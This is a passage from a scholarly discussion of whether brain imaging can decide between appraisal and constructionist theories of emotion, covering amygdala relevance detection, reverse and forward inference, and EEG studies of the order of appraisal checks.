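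Arousal or ambiguity, instead of relevance, could explain this list. Many of the items are arousing, and in two experiments with smells and tastes, amygdala activity varied with the intensity of the stimulus but not with its pleasantness. Sander and colleagues object that sad material activates the amygdala without being very arousing, and that fearful and angry faces activate it to different degrees although people find them about equally arousing. Paul Whalen had suggested that the amygdala responds to ambiguity. A fearful face shows that there is danger but not where it is, whereas an angry face makes the source clear. Sander and colleagues can fit this into their account by saying that ambiguous signs of danger are especially relevant.

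The concept of relevance is so broad that it may explain nothing. If researchers call a stimulus relevant because the amygdala responded to it, no result could count against the hypothesis that the amygdala responds to relevance. The best evidence therefore comes from experiments that change how much a stimulus matters to a person without changing the stimulus.

LaBar and colleagues (2001) showed people pictures of food when they were hungry and when they were full, and the amygdala responded more strongly when they were hungry. Pictures of food are not threatening, so the response is not confined to threats. The pictures were the same on both occasions, so the response must also depend partly on the viewer's state. Hinton and colleagues (2004) found a similar effect without showing any food. Their participants imagined sitting in a restaurant and chose what they would most like from a personalised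 menu, and amygdala activity rose when they did this hungry but not when they did it full.

In *Affective Flexibility*, Cunningham, Van Bavel and Haas (2008) varied participants' task rather than their needs. They showed participants famous names, such as Adolf Hitler and Mother Teresa. When participants rated how good or bad they found each person overall, both positive and negative names activated the amygdala. When they rated only how positive each person was, the positive names activated it and the negative ones did not. A fear module should have reacted to Hitler in both tasks. The amygdala apparently did not, which suggests that a person's current goal can influence its response. A module is supposed to exclude that kind of influence.

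This result also held up when Lumian and McRae repeated the experiment in 2017 with a preregistered plan, asking for overall attitudes, positive associations only or negative associations only. They found the same interaction between the task and the ratings, and FORRT's *Affective Flexibility*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists their replication as a success.

This flexibility has limits. Stillman, Van Bavel and Cunningham report in *Valence Asymmetries in the Human Amygdala* that negative pictures raised amygdala activity whatever the task, while positive pictures did so only when the task made them relevant. They suggest that this is because threats usually require action, whereas people can often safely ignore something pleasant. A relevance theorist can accept that explanation, since a threat matters even to someone busy with something else. The explanation also fits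 the view that the amygdala gives danger special treatment, but not the view that it handles only danger.

Defenders of the fear module can still argue that it is only part of the amygdala. The amygdala consists of several nuclei, and one of them might serve fear while the others respond to food, faces and rewards. In 2005 Sander and colleagues acknowledged that neither imaging nor brain damage allowed firm conclusions about individual nuclei in humans. They preferred a single function for the whole structure, partly because the sizes of its nuclei have changed together across mammalian evolution, which is rather indirect evidence. The hunger and names experiments refute the claim that the whole amygdala is a fear module, but they leave open whether it contains one.

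### A direct test, and the state of the question in 2026

The goal in the names experiment lasted only a few minutes in a scanner. Appraisal theorists usually mean something deeper by a concern, such as Maria's standing at work. Murray, Kutlikova and colleagues, including Brosch and Sander, wrote in *The Amygdala and Appraised Concern-Relevance* (2023) that as far as they knew, nobody had yet tested the hypothesis directly with long-term personal goals, twenty years after Sander, Grafman and Zalla proposed it.

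Thirty-five students did three dull tasks with letters, such as pressing one key for a "d" with exactly two apostrophes around it and another key for anything else. The researchers told them that one task predicted academic and professional success, another would determine their pay (between 25 and 40 Swiss francs), and a third only served to calibrate the scanner. They varied which story went with which task from student to student, so the letters themselves could not explain any difference. Afterwards the students filled in a questionnaire about how much they enjoyed learning and achievement for their own sake.

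In the task that supposedly predicted success, the amygdala's response to target letters, relative to other letters, was larger in students with higher motivation scores. The other two tasks showed no such relationship. A letter "d" is about as neutral as a stimulus can be, so it is hard to attribute the result to threat or pleasantness.

The result is less decisive than the design, because it depends on differences between people in a small sample and Murray and colleagues did not preregister their analysis. Arousal also remains a possible explanation, since a keen student who believes that a test will reveal her academic future may be more nervous or excited during it. The ratings they describe do not settle this, because students rated how difficult and important each task was, not what they felt.

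Recent work has broadened the functions attributed to the amygdala without agreeing on how to describe its role. *The amygdala and the pursuit of future rewards*, a review from 2025, describes neurons in the primate amygdala that take part in economic choice and planning. *Emotion regulation capacity lacks a shared neural signature*, from October 2026, calls the amygdala's role debated, noting that its activity tracks negative feeling in large studies but that it also responds to positive and otherwise salient things. It concludes that the amygdala supports attention, memory and bodily regulation, none of which is specific to emotion. This conclusion would fit relevance theories and constructionism equally well, since constructionists read the same responses as signs of salience. Constructionists also appeal to relevance. *Putting Emotional Memories in Context* (2026) describes the self-relevance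 of emotional stimuli as an important aspect of constructionist theory.

Other new results are harder to describe with a one-word function. Jang and Kragel (2025), in *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks*, deliberately avoided concepts such as threat and arousal. They recorded people watching a full-length film and built models that predicted amygdala activity from the visual input alone. They then generated artificial images to drive the models of different parts of the amygdala, and the images for different parts differed in simple visual properties. Some apparent responses to relevance may therefore be responses to how relevant things tend to look. Appearance cannot explain the effect of hunger, because the pictures stayed the same, but it might explain the responses to some of the many stimuli listed at the start of the argument.

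It is also unclear whether relevance to the task changes the response to fear itself. In one group of 20 people in *Neural Substrates of Attentional Control During Emotional Processing* (2026), fearful faces seemed to activate the left amygdala more than the right when the faces mattered to the task, but the direct comparison fell just short of statistical significance.

### Goals, causes, norms and a missing variable

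For goal congruence, Brosch and Sander rely on research into how people monitor their own performance. In the Stroop task, a person has to name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, such as "red" in blue ink. The anterior cingulate cortex becomes more active when the word and ink colour conflict or when the person makes a mistake, and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex then increases control. Few researchers have studied what happens when people succeed. Tricomi and Fiez (2008) found that when participants were learning a complicated task, feedback that they had succeeded raised activity in the caudate nucleus, which also processes rewards.

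The link to emotion is closer for goal congruence than for novelty, because activity in the anterior cingulate predicts increases in bodily arousal and negative feeling. But a conflict between two colour names is quite different from a setback in life. The participants were also pursuing goals set by an experimenter and were presumably watching for errors, so Brosch and Sander decline to say whether people evaluate goal congruence automatically.

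Research on agency began by asking people whether a movement they saw was their own. Attributing the movement to someone else involves the temporo-parietal junction, the precuneus and the medial prefrontal cortex, which also help people work out what others think and intend. Attributing it to oneself involves the insula and motor regions. Seidel and colleagues (2010) asked people to attribute the causes of social behaviour, which is closer to the case of Maria and her colleague. Blaming or crediting someone else again involved the left temporo-parietal junction and the precuneus, but taking responsibility oneself now involved the right temporo-parietal junction. The regions involved in attributing something to oneself therefore depend on what is being attributed, and Brosch and Sander conclude that agency appraisal may use different processes for different kinds of behaviour. People feel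 guilt when they blame themselves and anger when they blame others, but deciding who moved a hand arouses neither, so the connection between these findings and emotion is mostly theoretical.

Brosch and Sander draw partly on their own work for norms and values. Brosch and colleagues (2011) asked people to divide money between themselves and a charity. Those with more egoistic values gave less, and showed more activity in the amygdala and the ventral striatum when they kept the money. So a person's values can change how rewarding an option is, at least by this measure. Following a norm against one's own interest instead involves the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, apparently to hold back the selfish response. Brosch and Sander suggest from this contrast that people may check an action against their values automatically but need more effort to check it against a norm. The suggestion goes well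 beyond the data, because obeying a norm against one's own interest is a different act from noticing that somebody has broken one. Maria, for example, sees the breach at once when her colleague insults her in public, and she has no temptation to resist.

Their list has a serious gap. In 2013 they could find hardly any imaging research on coping potential, the variable that separates fear from anger most clearly in Scherer's theory. In the predictions that Sander and colleagues set out in 2005, fear and hot anger both follow sudden, unfamiliar and unpredictable events that obstruct a goal and require urgent action, but power is very low in fear and high in anger. A theory of the appraising brain that covers novelty and relevance but not power can explain why Maria reacts to the remark, but not why she answers back when a more junior colleague might have been frightened. Researchers have since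 begun to study coping potential with EEG.

### Five networks

An evaluation is only part of an emotion, so appraisal theorists also need an account of how it changes the body, the face and the feeling. Sander, Grandjean and Scherer (2018), in *An Appraisal-Driven Componential Approach to the Emotional Brain*, divide the emotional brain into five networks, one for each component of an emotion:

- The elicitation network carries out the appraisals, with the amygdala at the core of relevance detection.
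- The expression network produces facial, vocal and bodily expressions. It ranges from the periaqueductal grey in the brainstem, which is crucial for screaming, to frontal areas that plan a polite smile.
- The action tendency network prepares a person to approach, avoid or attack, and includes the basal ganglia, the supplementary motor area and parts of the prefrontal and cingulate cortex.
- The autonomic reaction network produces bodily changes and represents them, the latter partly in the insula and the somatosensory cortex.
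- The feeling network brings the other components together in conscious experience. It too involves the insula and somatosensory cortex, along with the ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

No network belongs to a particular emotion. Anger and fear both use all five, but differ in what each network does and in how the networks synchronize. Appraisals drive the other four networks, which also affect appraisals. Sander and colleagues call appraisal constitutive of emotion as well as causal, meaning that the evaluation is the first stage of the emotion and so a part of it, much as encoding is the first stage of memory. Clore and Ortony instead mean that appraisals merely describe what an experience contains. Sander and colleagues treat explicitly categorizing and naming the feeling as an optional last step, which they suspect people often skip.

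The proposal is currently more a research plan than a finding. Its authors define the networks by their functions and acknowledge that much of the brain data is missing. Evidence is scarcest for elicitation, where they say little research has aimed directly at finding the brain areas involved. This gap is awkward for appraisal theorists because elicitation is where their theory differs from the others, which also accept that emotions involve expression, bodily change and feeling. The plan does raise questions that experiments could answer, such as whether changes in the autonomic network depend on prior appraisals.

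### From a responsive region to a cause of emotion

The chief weakness of the case, as Brosch and Sander acknowledge, is that most of the researchers they cite were studying memory, attention, error or social judgement, and did not connect their findings with how emotions start. People often notice new things, such as a different brand of coffee in the office kitchen, and usually feel little about them. A region that responds to novelty may therefore supply information that is sometimes used in emotion, without containing an appraisal that causes one.

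Inferring evaluations from active brain regions is also a problem. Cunningham and Brosch, in *Motivational Salience*, criticised the habit of concluding that people are afraid whenever their amygdala is active. This reverse inference, from activity in a region to a mental process, fails if the region takes part in many processes. The same objection applies to concluding from amygdala activity that a person has found something relevant. In Brosch and Sander's review, the amygdala responds to novelty, relevance and personal values, and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex serves both goals and norms. The anterior cingulate, which they describe as detecting blocked goals, also appears in the 2026 meta-analysis of novelty. Appraisals overlap in the brain much as emotion categories do, and a theory with one region for each appraisal would fail the test that Lindquist and colleagues set for locationism.

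Appraisal theorists reply that they hold no such theory, since their checks use general-purpose brain systems. The hippocampus can compare an event with memory whether or not the person becomes emotional. If the event also matters to the person, the result helps shape the response. In 2005, Sander and colleagues had already allowed for each check to run at three levels: innate reactions, learned associations and deliberate thought. On that view, a loud bang and a surprising clause in a contract can both count as novel, although the brain detects them in different ways.

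This is a reasonable position, and it fits the novelty data better than a single detector would. But in the same 2005 paper, Sander and colleagues proposed that finding specialised networks could be evidence that specific appraisals exist, so the absence of such networks has to count against the theory at least a little. And if any region may carry out any appraisal, a map of regions is little help in deciding whether appraisals cause emotions. To test that, an experimenter would have to change how relevant an event is, or how much power a person has over it, and show that brain activity changes first. The change in activity would then have to predict what happens to the person's body, behaviour and feelings. Murray and colleagues carried out the first part of such an experiment, and adding the second would not take much.

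## The argument that the imaging results favour neither theory

In 2012, *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the constructionist meta-analysis by Lindquist and colleagues with short commentaries by other researchers and a reply, as it does for its main articles. Two appraisal theorists, Scherer and Sander, contributed commentaries. Neither disputed the results, but both argued that appraisal theory could explain them too.

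### Scherer's commentary

Before leaving appraisal theories out of their comparison, Lindquist and colleagues described some of them in a way that made them sound locationist. They said that, in these theories, dedicated mechanisms in the mind interpret an event and automatically trigger the matching emotion. Scherer rejected this account of his theory in *Neuroscience findings are consistent with appraisal theories of emotion* (2012). The checks he proposes rely on the brain's general machinery for perceiving, associating, categorizing and inferring, and they can combine to produce an almost unlimited number of emotions. A theory of this kind cannot assign each emotion its own brain region, so evidence against such regions does not count against it.

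He also thought that the positive findings fitted his theory. Here are the two readings of four of them.

| Where the activity was | Constructionist reading | Scherer's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Amygdala | Signals that something in the outside world is salient | Detects relevance at a low level |
| Anterior insula | Brings bodily feelings into awareness | Represents bodily changes, which then influence further appraisal |
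| Orbitofrontal cortex | Combines information from the body and the world to guide behaviour | Integrates the different systems that take part in an emotion |
| Regions for conceptualization | Turn core affect into a particular emotion | Categorize an emotion that is already under way |

The two readings are often similar. Brosch made the comparison more explicit a year later. He suggested that the bodily feeling an early appraisal produces resembles core affect, and that combining this feeling with later appraisals is somewhat like conceptualization. He thought the two camps proposed rather similar mechanisms under different names.

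The two theories do differ over the role of the brain regions used for conceptualization. For a constructionist, Maria is not angry until she has conceptualized her state. For Scherer, her anger begins before that, and she may become conscious of it and categorize it if its components synchronize strongly enough. But on both theories, these regions should be active in many emotion experiments. As Scherer pointed out, finding the regions that people use to categorize does not show when they categorize or what effects it has.

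He made a similar point about core affect, which constructionists describe as a single system with two independent dimensions, pleasantness and arousal. The meta-analysis did not test that description, and nearly every theory of emotion implies that the brain registers whether things are pleasant.

One weakness of Scherer's argument is that he made it after seeing the results. It is easier to show that a theory is compatible with a finding than to predict the finding. The amygdala is an exception, because Sander, Grafman and Zalla had proposed in 2003 that it detects relevance. The constructionists had predicted that the same regions would be active across emotions. Their prediction is a reason to trust that constructionism implies the overlap, but it does not make the overlap less likely under Scherer's theory.

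### The constructionists' reply

Lindquist and colleagues answered that they had left out appraisal theories because these theories usually contain no specific hypotheses about whether emotions come from particular places, fixed circuits or general networks in the brain. They added that appraisals would need testing against the constructionists' ingredients only if appraisals are causes. If appraisals are instead contents, which merely describe an experience, they wrote that Scherer would have to explain what his extra layer of description adds.

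They attributed the descriptive view to Scherer's commentary, perhaps because he had called appraisals "content criteria". But he seems to have meant what each check assesses, such as whether something is new. In the same passage he wrote that the results of the checks produce changes in motivation, body and feeling. His theory therefore treats appraisals as causes, and the reply itself called for a comparison for such theories that the meta-analysis had not made.

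The authors also sorted the commentators in a table that contrasted basic emotion theory with constructionism. They put Scherer on the basic emotion side for the claim that an event or its interpretation triggers an emotion in an obligatory way, although he had just denied that his theory involves a limited set of automatically triggered emotions. They put Sander on the same side for that claim, but on the constructionist side for the claim that emotions have no brain locations of their own. The two columns left no place for a theory that agrees with constructionism about brain regions but disagrees about causes. Brosch complained more generally that constructionists exaggerate the disagreement when they take Roseman's discrete emotions as typical of appraisal theory, and understate it when they take Clore and Ortony's descriptive version as typical.

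### Natural kinds and networks

The philosopher Andrea Scarantino went further and argued that the results did not decide the matter even against natural kind theories, which treat emotions as real biological categories that cause behaviour and bodily changes. He agreed that no brain region is specific to a single emotion but argued, as Celeghin and colleagues later did, that a region's function depends on the network it is working in. Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, is involved in preparing movements as well as in language, yet neuroscientists still regard it as specialized for language. A network could therefore be specialized for disgust even if each of its parts also did other things.

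Scarantino added that everyday words such as "anger" probably cover several kinds of emotion. If so, there could be several networks for anger, and a search for what all cases of anger share would fail even though each kind was biologically real.

Scarantino also disputed the constructionists' claim that widely distributed networks for particular emotions would be consistent with their theory. He thought such networks would refute it, because constructionists regard emotions as effects of more general processes and not as causes in their own right. In their reply, Lindquist and colleagues distinguished between an inherited anatomical network and one that the brain assembles for the occasion. They conceded that the second kind could support a weak version of basic emotion theory, but only if it were active consistently and specifically for one emotion.

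They also asked how anyone would identify Scarantino's kinds of anger in advance, and suggested that context might help. In an experiment by Wilson-Mendenhall and colleagues (2011), people constructed experiences of fear and anger in both physical and social situations. Brain activity for fear and anger largely overlapped, while physical and social situations produced distinctive responses. Lindquist and colleagues proposed treating context as a further ingredient of emotion. Scarantino could instead say that fear of injury and fear of embarrassment are different kinds of fear. An appraisal theorist could say that the situations differ in what is at stake and what a person can do about it. The experiment is a problem for anyone who expects all fear to produce one pattern of brain activity, but it gives little reason to prefer any of these three explanations over the others.

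### Salience and relevance

The two theories are most alike in what they say about the amygdala. Lindquist and colleagues wrote that it signals whether sights, sounds and other outside events are motivationally salient, and they cited the 2003 review by Sander, Grafman and Zalla as a similar view. In his commentary, Sander presented that review's relevance hypothesis as an alternative to the view of Lindquist and colleagues. His reason concerned whether relevance detection comes before the bodily response, which a map of active regions cannot show.

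Scherer objected that salience covers only one aspect of relevance. His relevance check also covers a person's goals, and something can affect those without standing out. An email telling Maria that her project has lost its funding may look like every other email in her inbox. Whether the objection succeeds depends on what the constructionists mean by "salient". They define motivational salience as whether something is good or bad for an organism, to be approached or avoided, and by that definition the email is salient. But when they explain their amygdala results, they rely on a narrower sense, in which salient things are novel, unusual or hard to interpret, and Scherer's objection works against that sense.

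Other commentators used the two ideas almost interchangeably. Angelica Staniloiu and Hans Markowitsch cited a study in which the amygdala was active when people recalled real events from their own lives, but not when they recalled fictitious ones. They concluded that the amygdala codes personal relevance, and offered this as support for Lindquist and colleagues. Lisa Hechtman and colleagues reported that Japanese participants showed more amygdala activity than Americans in response to negative stimuli. They attributed this to greater vigilance in collectivist cultures, which they described in constructionist terms as core affect and executive attention. An appraisal theorist could explain the same difference by saying that people with different values find different things relevant.

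Evidence could still distinguish the two hypotheses. Lindquist and colleagues link amygdala activity to uncertainty about what a sensation means or how to respond to it, while a relevance theorist would expect a response to something important even when it is familiar and easy to interpret. Lindquist and colleagues also say that the amygdala responds more to sensations from the outside world, but a memory can be as relevant as a picture. The existing evidence on memories does not separate the two views. In the meta-analysis, activity in the left amygdala was less likely when people recalled or imagined something, while Staniloiu and Markowitsch's example shows more activity for real memories than for fictitious ones. These findings are compatible, since memories may activate the amygdala less than pictures do, and important memories may still activate it more than unimportant ones.

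Clear evidence that the amygdala responds to uncertainty rather than relevance, or the reverse, would still not decide between the theories. If it responds to uncertainty, appraisal theorists could look for relevance detection elsewhere in the brain. Constructionists could accept that it responds to relevance and say that relevance is what changes core affect.

### From an active region to a process

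All these readings depend on reverse inference, the step from activity in a region to a mental process. In 2006 Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, used Bayes' rule to work out how much such an inference is worth:

P(process | activity) = P(activity | process) × P(process) ÷ P(activity)

The left side is the probability that a mental process took place, given activity in the region. On the right, P(activity | process) is the probability of activity when the process takes place, P(process) is how likely the process was before anyone looked at the scan, and P(activity) is how often the region is active overall. If a region is active during most tasks, P(activity) is high, so activity there is weak evidence for any particular process.

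Poldrack applied the rule to language and Broca's area, using a database of published imaging results. Activity appeared in the area in 166 of 869 comparisons that involved language (19 percent) and in 199 of 2,353 that did not (8.5 percent). The first rate is about 2.3 times the second, so someone who initially thought a task equally likely to involve language or not should put the probability that it does at 69 percent after seeing activity in Broca's area. By a common convention, a ratio below 3 is weak evidence. The ratio rose to 4.5 when Poldrack examined a cube 4 millimetres wide instead of 20, so a more precise location can strengthen the evidence.

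This is a small gain for one of the best-known pairings in neuroscience, and the regions in the emotion debate are no easier to interpret. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies*, a guide from 2025, notes that learning, surprise and attention all activate the amygdala. *When fixing problems kills personal development*, from 2023, explains that researchers used to take activity in the anterior cingulate cortex as a sign of mental conflict, but later found that physical or mental effort also produces it. Appraisal theorists who associate this region with blocked goals have the same difficulty, since people often try harder when a goal is blocked. The 2023 paper nevertheless argues that rejecting all reverse inference is too pessimistic, and Poldrack's figures support this, because 69 percent is better than 50.

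Behavioural evidence can strengthen inferences from brain activity. Joshua Greene and his colleagues scanned people considering moral dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to save several others, and inferred from the brain activity that emotion was involved. They also found that people took longer to approve of such acts than to condemn them, which they attributed to emotional conflict. Poldrack thought the scans and response times together made a stronger case than the scans alone. Critics still object to inferring emotion from brain activity in this way. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, from 2025, argues that the regions in question take part in too many processes.

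Separating salience from relevance is harder still. Poldrack's method requires a database that records which experiments involved a given process, and he found that existing databases used very broad labels, such as "attention" and "reasoning". Finer labels would not help much here, because researchers would label the same experiments in both ways. If a hungry person looks at a picture of cake, one theorist would call the person's response relevance detection and another would call it salience detection.

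### From a process to a theory

Knowing for certain that a process had taken place would favour one theory only if the theories disagreed about how often it takes place. For example, if constructionists expected conceptualization in every emotion and an appraisal theorist expected it in half of them, knowing that it took place in a given emotion would favour constructionism by two to one.

A scan provides weaker evidence, because it shows activity, not the process itself. Suppose a region is as selective for conceptualization as Broca's area is for language. Under constructionism, the chance of activity is then 19 percent. Under the appraisal theory, it is 19 percent in half the cases and 8.5 percent in the other half, or just under 14 percent overall. Activity in the region would therefore favour constructionism by about 1.4 to one. If Scherer meant that evidence of categorization is equally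 likely under every theory, he was not quite right, but such evidence favours constructionism only slightly.

The overlap between emotions, which Lindquist and colleagues made their main finding, gives constructionism no advantage over appraisal theory. Suppose the probability of finding a region that fear and anger share is 0.9 under constructionism, 0.9 under a dimensional appraisal theory and 0.1 under locationism. Finding such a region then favours each of the first two theories over locationism by a likelihood ratio of 9, but the ratio between those two is 1. Someone who first gave each theory a probability of one third should now give constructionism and appraisal theory about 47 percent each, and locationism about 5 percent.

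Both camps can therefore truthfully say that the finding made their theory more probable, but all of the added probability came from locationism. If researchers then find a second shared region, and the two findings are independent, constructionism and appraisal theory each rise to just under 50 percent and locationism falls below 1 percent. Further shared regions barely change these probabilities. This may be why another decade of studies showing overlap did so little to resolve the dispute between constructionists and appraisal theorists.

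### The sceptical argument

Better experiments might not help either. Some psychologists doubt that imaging can decide between psychological theories at all, and *Brain Imaging, Forward Inference, and Theories of Reasoning* names Max Coltheart as one of them. The basic worry is that a psychological theory describes what the mind does, not where in the brain it does it. If conceptualization turned out to depend on regions outside the default network, constructionists could change their claim about its location and keep their theory. Appraisal theorists could do the same for any of their appraisal checks.

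Both theories also allow varied patterns of brain activity, since they expect episodes of anger to differ in the brain when the situations differ. Even sympathetic commentators Paul Smaldino and Jeffrey Schank called the constructionist model vague, though perhaps necessarily so.

Each side has accused the other of making claims that no evidence could refute. Scherer said this of the idea that an emotion requires a conceptual act, which he regarded as a definition. Barrett said it of what she calls the classical view, in which she includes Scherer's theory. In *Functionalism Cannot Save the Classical View of Emotion*, she complained that defenders of that view respond to every failure to find the physical basis of an emotion by inventing finer categories or asking for better data. That is a reasonable complaint against theories in which each emotion has a distinct biological basis, but Scherer's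 is not one of them.

Another difficulty is that the brain may reach the same state by several routes. Lindquist and colleagues point out that a threatened rat may freeze, avoid the place, kick bedding towards the threat or attack it, and that these actions depend on different circuits. They conclude that anyone who claims to have found the circuit for fear in animals must accept that there are many. Scarantino would probably agree, since he expects several kinds of fear. An appraisal theorist might say that the rat's response depends on whether it can escape or fight back. Finding several circuits therefore counts against a single fear mechanism but is compatible with all three accounts.

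These are good reasons to distrust the usual interpretations of emotion imaging, but they don't show that imaging can't test psychological theories. Reaction times and ratings also have more than one possible cause, and a determined theorist can reinterpret them too. If these problems ruled out imaging, they would also rule out most of experimental psychology.

### Forward inference

*Forward inference using functional neuroimaging* (Henson, 2006) proposed a way to compare theories without first knowing what each brain region does. The researcher finds two conditions that involve different processes according to one theory but the same processes according to the other. If the conditions produce qualitatively different patterns of brain activity, this is evidence for the first theory.

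His example comes from research on memory. People study a list of words and later try to recognize them, saying "remember" if they recall some detail of seeing the word and "know" if it only seems familiar. On one theory, the two answers reflect stronger and weaker memories of the same kind, while on another they reflect two processes, recollection and familiarity. Henson and his colleagues found that "remember" answers came with more activity in part of the posterior cingulate cortex, and "know" answers with more activity in part of the right frontal lobe. The single-process theory did not obviously explain this reversal, since on that theory a weaker memory should produce a weaker version of the same pattern.

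A reversal is not quite enough, because a single process might raise activity in one region and lower it in another. Henson therefore also required that, in at least one of the conditions, both regions change in the same direction relative to a third condition. Here the third condition was new words that people correctly identified as unstudied.

Defenders of the single-process theory could reply that people who find a word familiar but recall no details may check their memory more carefully, and that the frontal activity might reflect this checking. Henson and his colleagues tested this by asking people how confident they were. The frontal region was most active for low-confidence answers, whether people judged a word to be old or new, while the posterior cingulate region was most active when they were confident that a word was old. The results now fitted a theory with one kind of memory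 plus a checking process. Henson cites later experiments that found differences between recollection and familiarity even after researchers controlled for such decisions.

The first experiment forced the single-process theorists to add a testable claim, although it did not settle the debate. Henson answers the sceptic that an alternative interpretation deserves attention only if its author specifies it well enough for someone to run the next experiment. By that standard, anyone who replaces "salient" with "relevant" in the description of an amygdala result should also describe a stimulus to which the amygdala would respond on one account but not the other.

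### Why the method is hard to apply to emotion

Henson's method requires one condition with a process present and another with it absent. Neither theory readily provides such a pair. Brosch writes that people constantly appraise all incoming information, including information that leads to no emotion. Lindquist and colleagues describe core affect and conceptualization as also continuous, and as ingredients of every mental state. If both are right about their own theories, even viewing a neutral picture of a chair involves appraisal and conceptualization.

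Suppose participants in an imaging study hear the same criticism from someone they can answer back and from someone they cannot. An appraisal theorist would say that the same check of coping potential runs in both conditions and gives different results, while a constructionist would say that the two situations bring different past experiences to mind. Both would expect brain activity to differ between the conditions, so finding a difference would not favour either theory.

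Henson also assumes that a process uses the same brain regions in every condition of an experiment. Appraisal theorists cannot safely accept this, because they think an appraisal check can be an innate reaction, a learned association or deliberate thought. Two conditions might therefore produce different patterns of brain activity even if people were evaluating the same thing in both. Constructionists who believe that different brain structures can do the same job have a similar problem. Experimenters could reduce it by keeping the material and the kind of thinking as similar as possible across conditions, but they would still need the theories to predict different results.

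### Predictions that one theory makes and the other denies

A useful test therefore has to start from a prediction that follows from one theory and would be false, or at least much less likely, if the other were true. There are three places to look for one.

The first difference concerns the order of events. In Scherer's theory, certain evaluations come before others, and the earliest start the bodily response. Lindquist and colleagues reject any fixed sequence, so a reliable order across many situations would be more likely under Scherer's theory than under theirs. They might not accept this test, because in their 2012 reply they classed the idea that emotions unfold in a line as an assumption, which data cannot check. Scherer treats it as a hypothesis and cites EEG experiments in its support. Experiments can test whether the brain distinguishes new from familiar before it distinguishes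 helpful from harmful, even if it is a matter of definition whether an emotion has a clear beginning.

Researchers can also ask which features of an emotional event best account for the brain activity it produces. If appraisals produce that activity, ratings of relevance, agency or control should predict it better than emotion categories or core affect do, including when two events share the same emotion word. This result would count against constructionists who had predicted that categories or core affect would do better, but not against those who regard appraisals as descriptions of what a particular emotion contains. The test therefore also depends on what each side predicts beforehand.

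The psychologist Stephan Hamann pointed out in his commentary that imaging can show that a region is active during an emotion but not that the emotion depends on it. The most direct way to test this dependence is to remove or disrupt a process and see what happens to the emotion, either by studying patients with brain damage or by stimulating the brain. The theories differ sharply on what emotions depend on. Scherer objected that if emotions require conceptualization, then animals and children who cannot yet speak have none. Lindquist and colleagues largely accepted this. They believe that animals, infants and people without language have core affect but no discrete emotions such as anger, and that when a dog growls, the anger exists for the human observer and not for the dog.

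Part of this disagreement is about what to call an emotion. Barrett observes that a researcher who shocks a rat and measures its freezing learns about fear only by assuming that shocks cause fear and that fear causes freezing. A similar problem arises with a patient who has lost the concept of anger. If constructionists define anger as requiring the concept, the patient cannot be angry, whatever the brain scan or the patient's behaviour shows. An experiment on such patients would have to measure something that both sides accept, such as whether the patient still reacts differently to an insult and a threat that are equally unpleasant and arousing.

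## Whether evaluation comes before bodily feeling and categorization

In his commentary on Lindquist and colleagues, Sander turned the dispute about the amygdala into a question of timing. Both sides think the amygdala responds to things that matter, but they may disagree about what the response is for. If Maria's amygdala detects that her colleague's remark is relevant and so starts her bodily response, it has to become active before her heart speeds up. If it helps her brain work out why her heart is already racing, it can become active afterwards.

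Sander drew the second possibility from the constructionists' own definitions, in which core affect represents bodily changes and conceptualization predicts what caused them. Sander argued that the body must respond before the brain can represent the response, so something else must have started the response. Appraisal theories are about that earlier step.

Constructionists could accept much of this. Lindquist and colleagues also wrote that core affect depends partly on systems that control the internal organs and help an organism deal with salient things around it. That seems to allow salience to change core affect before anyone conceptualizes the change. An early amygdala response would therefore count against constructionists who think the amygdala only helps to explain existing feelings, but not against all constructionists.

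Scherer goes further, claiming that appraisals occur in a particular order and that they come before feeling and categorization. Nearly all the experiments test the first of these claims.

### The order of the checks

Researchers can test the order with EEG by showing a person a few hundred pictures, lining up the recordings at the moment each picture appeared, and averaging them so that unrelated activity mostly cancels out. If the averages for new and familiar pictures start to differ 95 milliseconds after a picture appears, the brain has distinguished new from familiar by then.

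Grandjean and Scherer reported two EEG studies of this kind in *Unpacking the Cognitive Architecture of Emotion Processes* (2008). They used emotional pictures in a version of the oddball task, in which rare items interrupt a run of common ones. They varied novelty, pleasantness, relevance to the task and goal congruence, which Scherer calls goal conduciveness. They concluded that the brain produces the results of these checks one after another. They also thought that the checks for novelty and pleasantness could be automatic, while the check for goal congruence takes more effort.

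Later summaries agree on the order but not on all the times. According to Brosch and Sander, the markers appeared at 95 milliseconds for novelty, 160 for relevance and 400 to 450 for goal congruence. Gentsch, Grandjean and Scherer (2015), in *Temporal dynamics and potential neural sources of goal conduciveness, control, and power*, give these intervals for the same work:

- novelty: 0 to 130 milliseconds;
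- pleasantness: 100 to 130;
- relevance: 130 to 380;
- goal congruence: 250 to 380.

The last interval ends before Brosch and Sander's marker for goal congruence begins, though the two summaries may rely on different measures. The intervals also overlap, and the one for pleasantness is entirely inside the one for novelty. So "sequential" can only mean that the effects begin in a certain order, since one check evidently does not have to finish before the next starts.

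van Peer, Grandjean and Scherer (2014), in *Sequential unfolding of appraisals*, looked more closely at novelty and pleasantness, again with an oddball task. Novelty affected the EEG at about 200 to 300 milliseconds and pleasantness at about 300 to 400, and the effect of pleasantness depended on whether the picture was new. The order was the one Scherer predicts, though both effects came much later than in 2008. The second effect may not have been about pleasantness, however. van Peer and colleagues describe it as a response to highly pleasant or unpleasant pictures. *Emotion-Antecedent Appraisal Checks*, which documents the data, reports that both kinds of picture were more arousing than the neutral ones and about equally arousing as each other. A brain that registered only arousal could have produced the same result.

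### Winning, losing and having a choice

In a 2013 gambling experiment, Gentsch and her colleagues tested checks that Scherer places later in the sequence. As predicted, the effect of winning or losing came first, at about 230 to 300 milliseconds, followed by the effect of power, meaning whether the player could do anything about the outcome, at about 350 to 600 milliseconds.

In 2015 they added a third variable, control, which in Scherer's theory means whether anyone could change the outcome. The participants were 24 female students. On each trial they chose one of two circles, and a symbol then appeared inside it. The symbol's shape showed whether they had won or lost 0.05 Swiss francs. Its colour showed whether they could accept or reject that outcome, or would have to take whatever the computer decided. The researchers manipulated control by giving participants a free choice on 75 percent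 of trials in some blocks and on only 25 percent in others.

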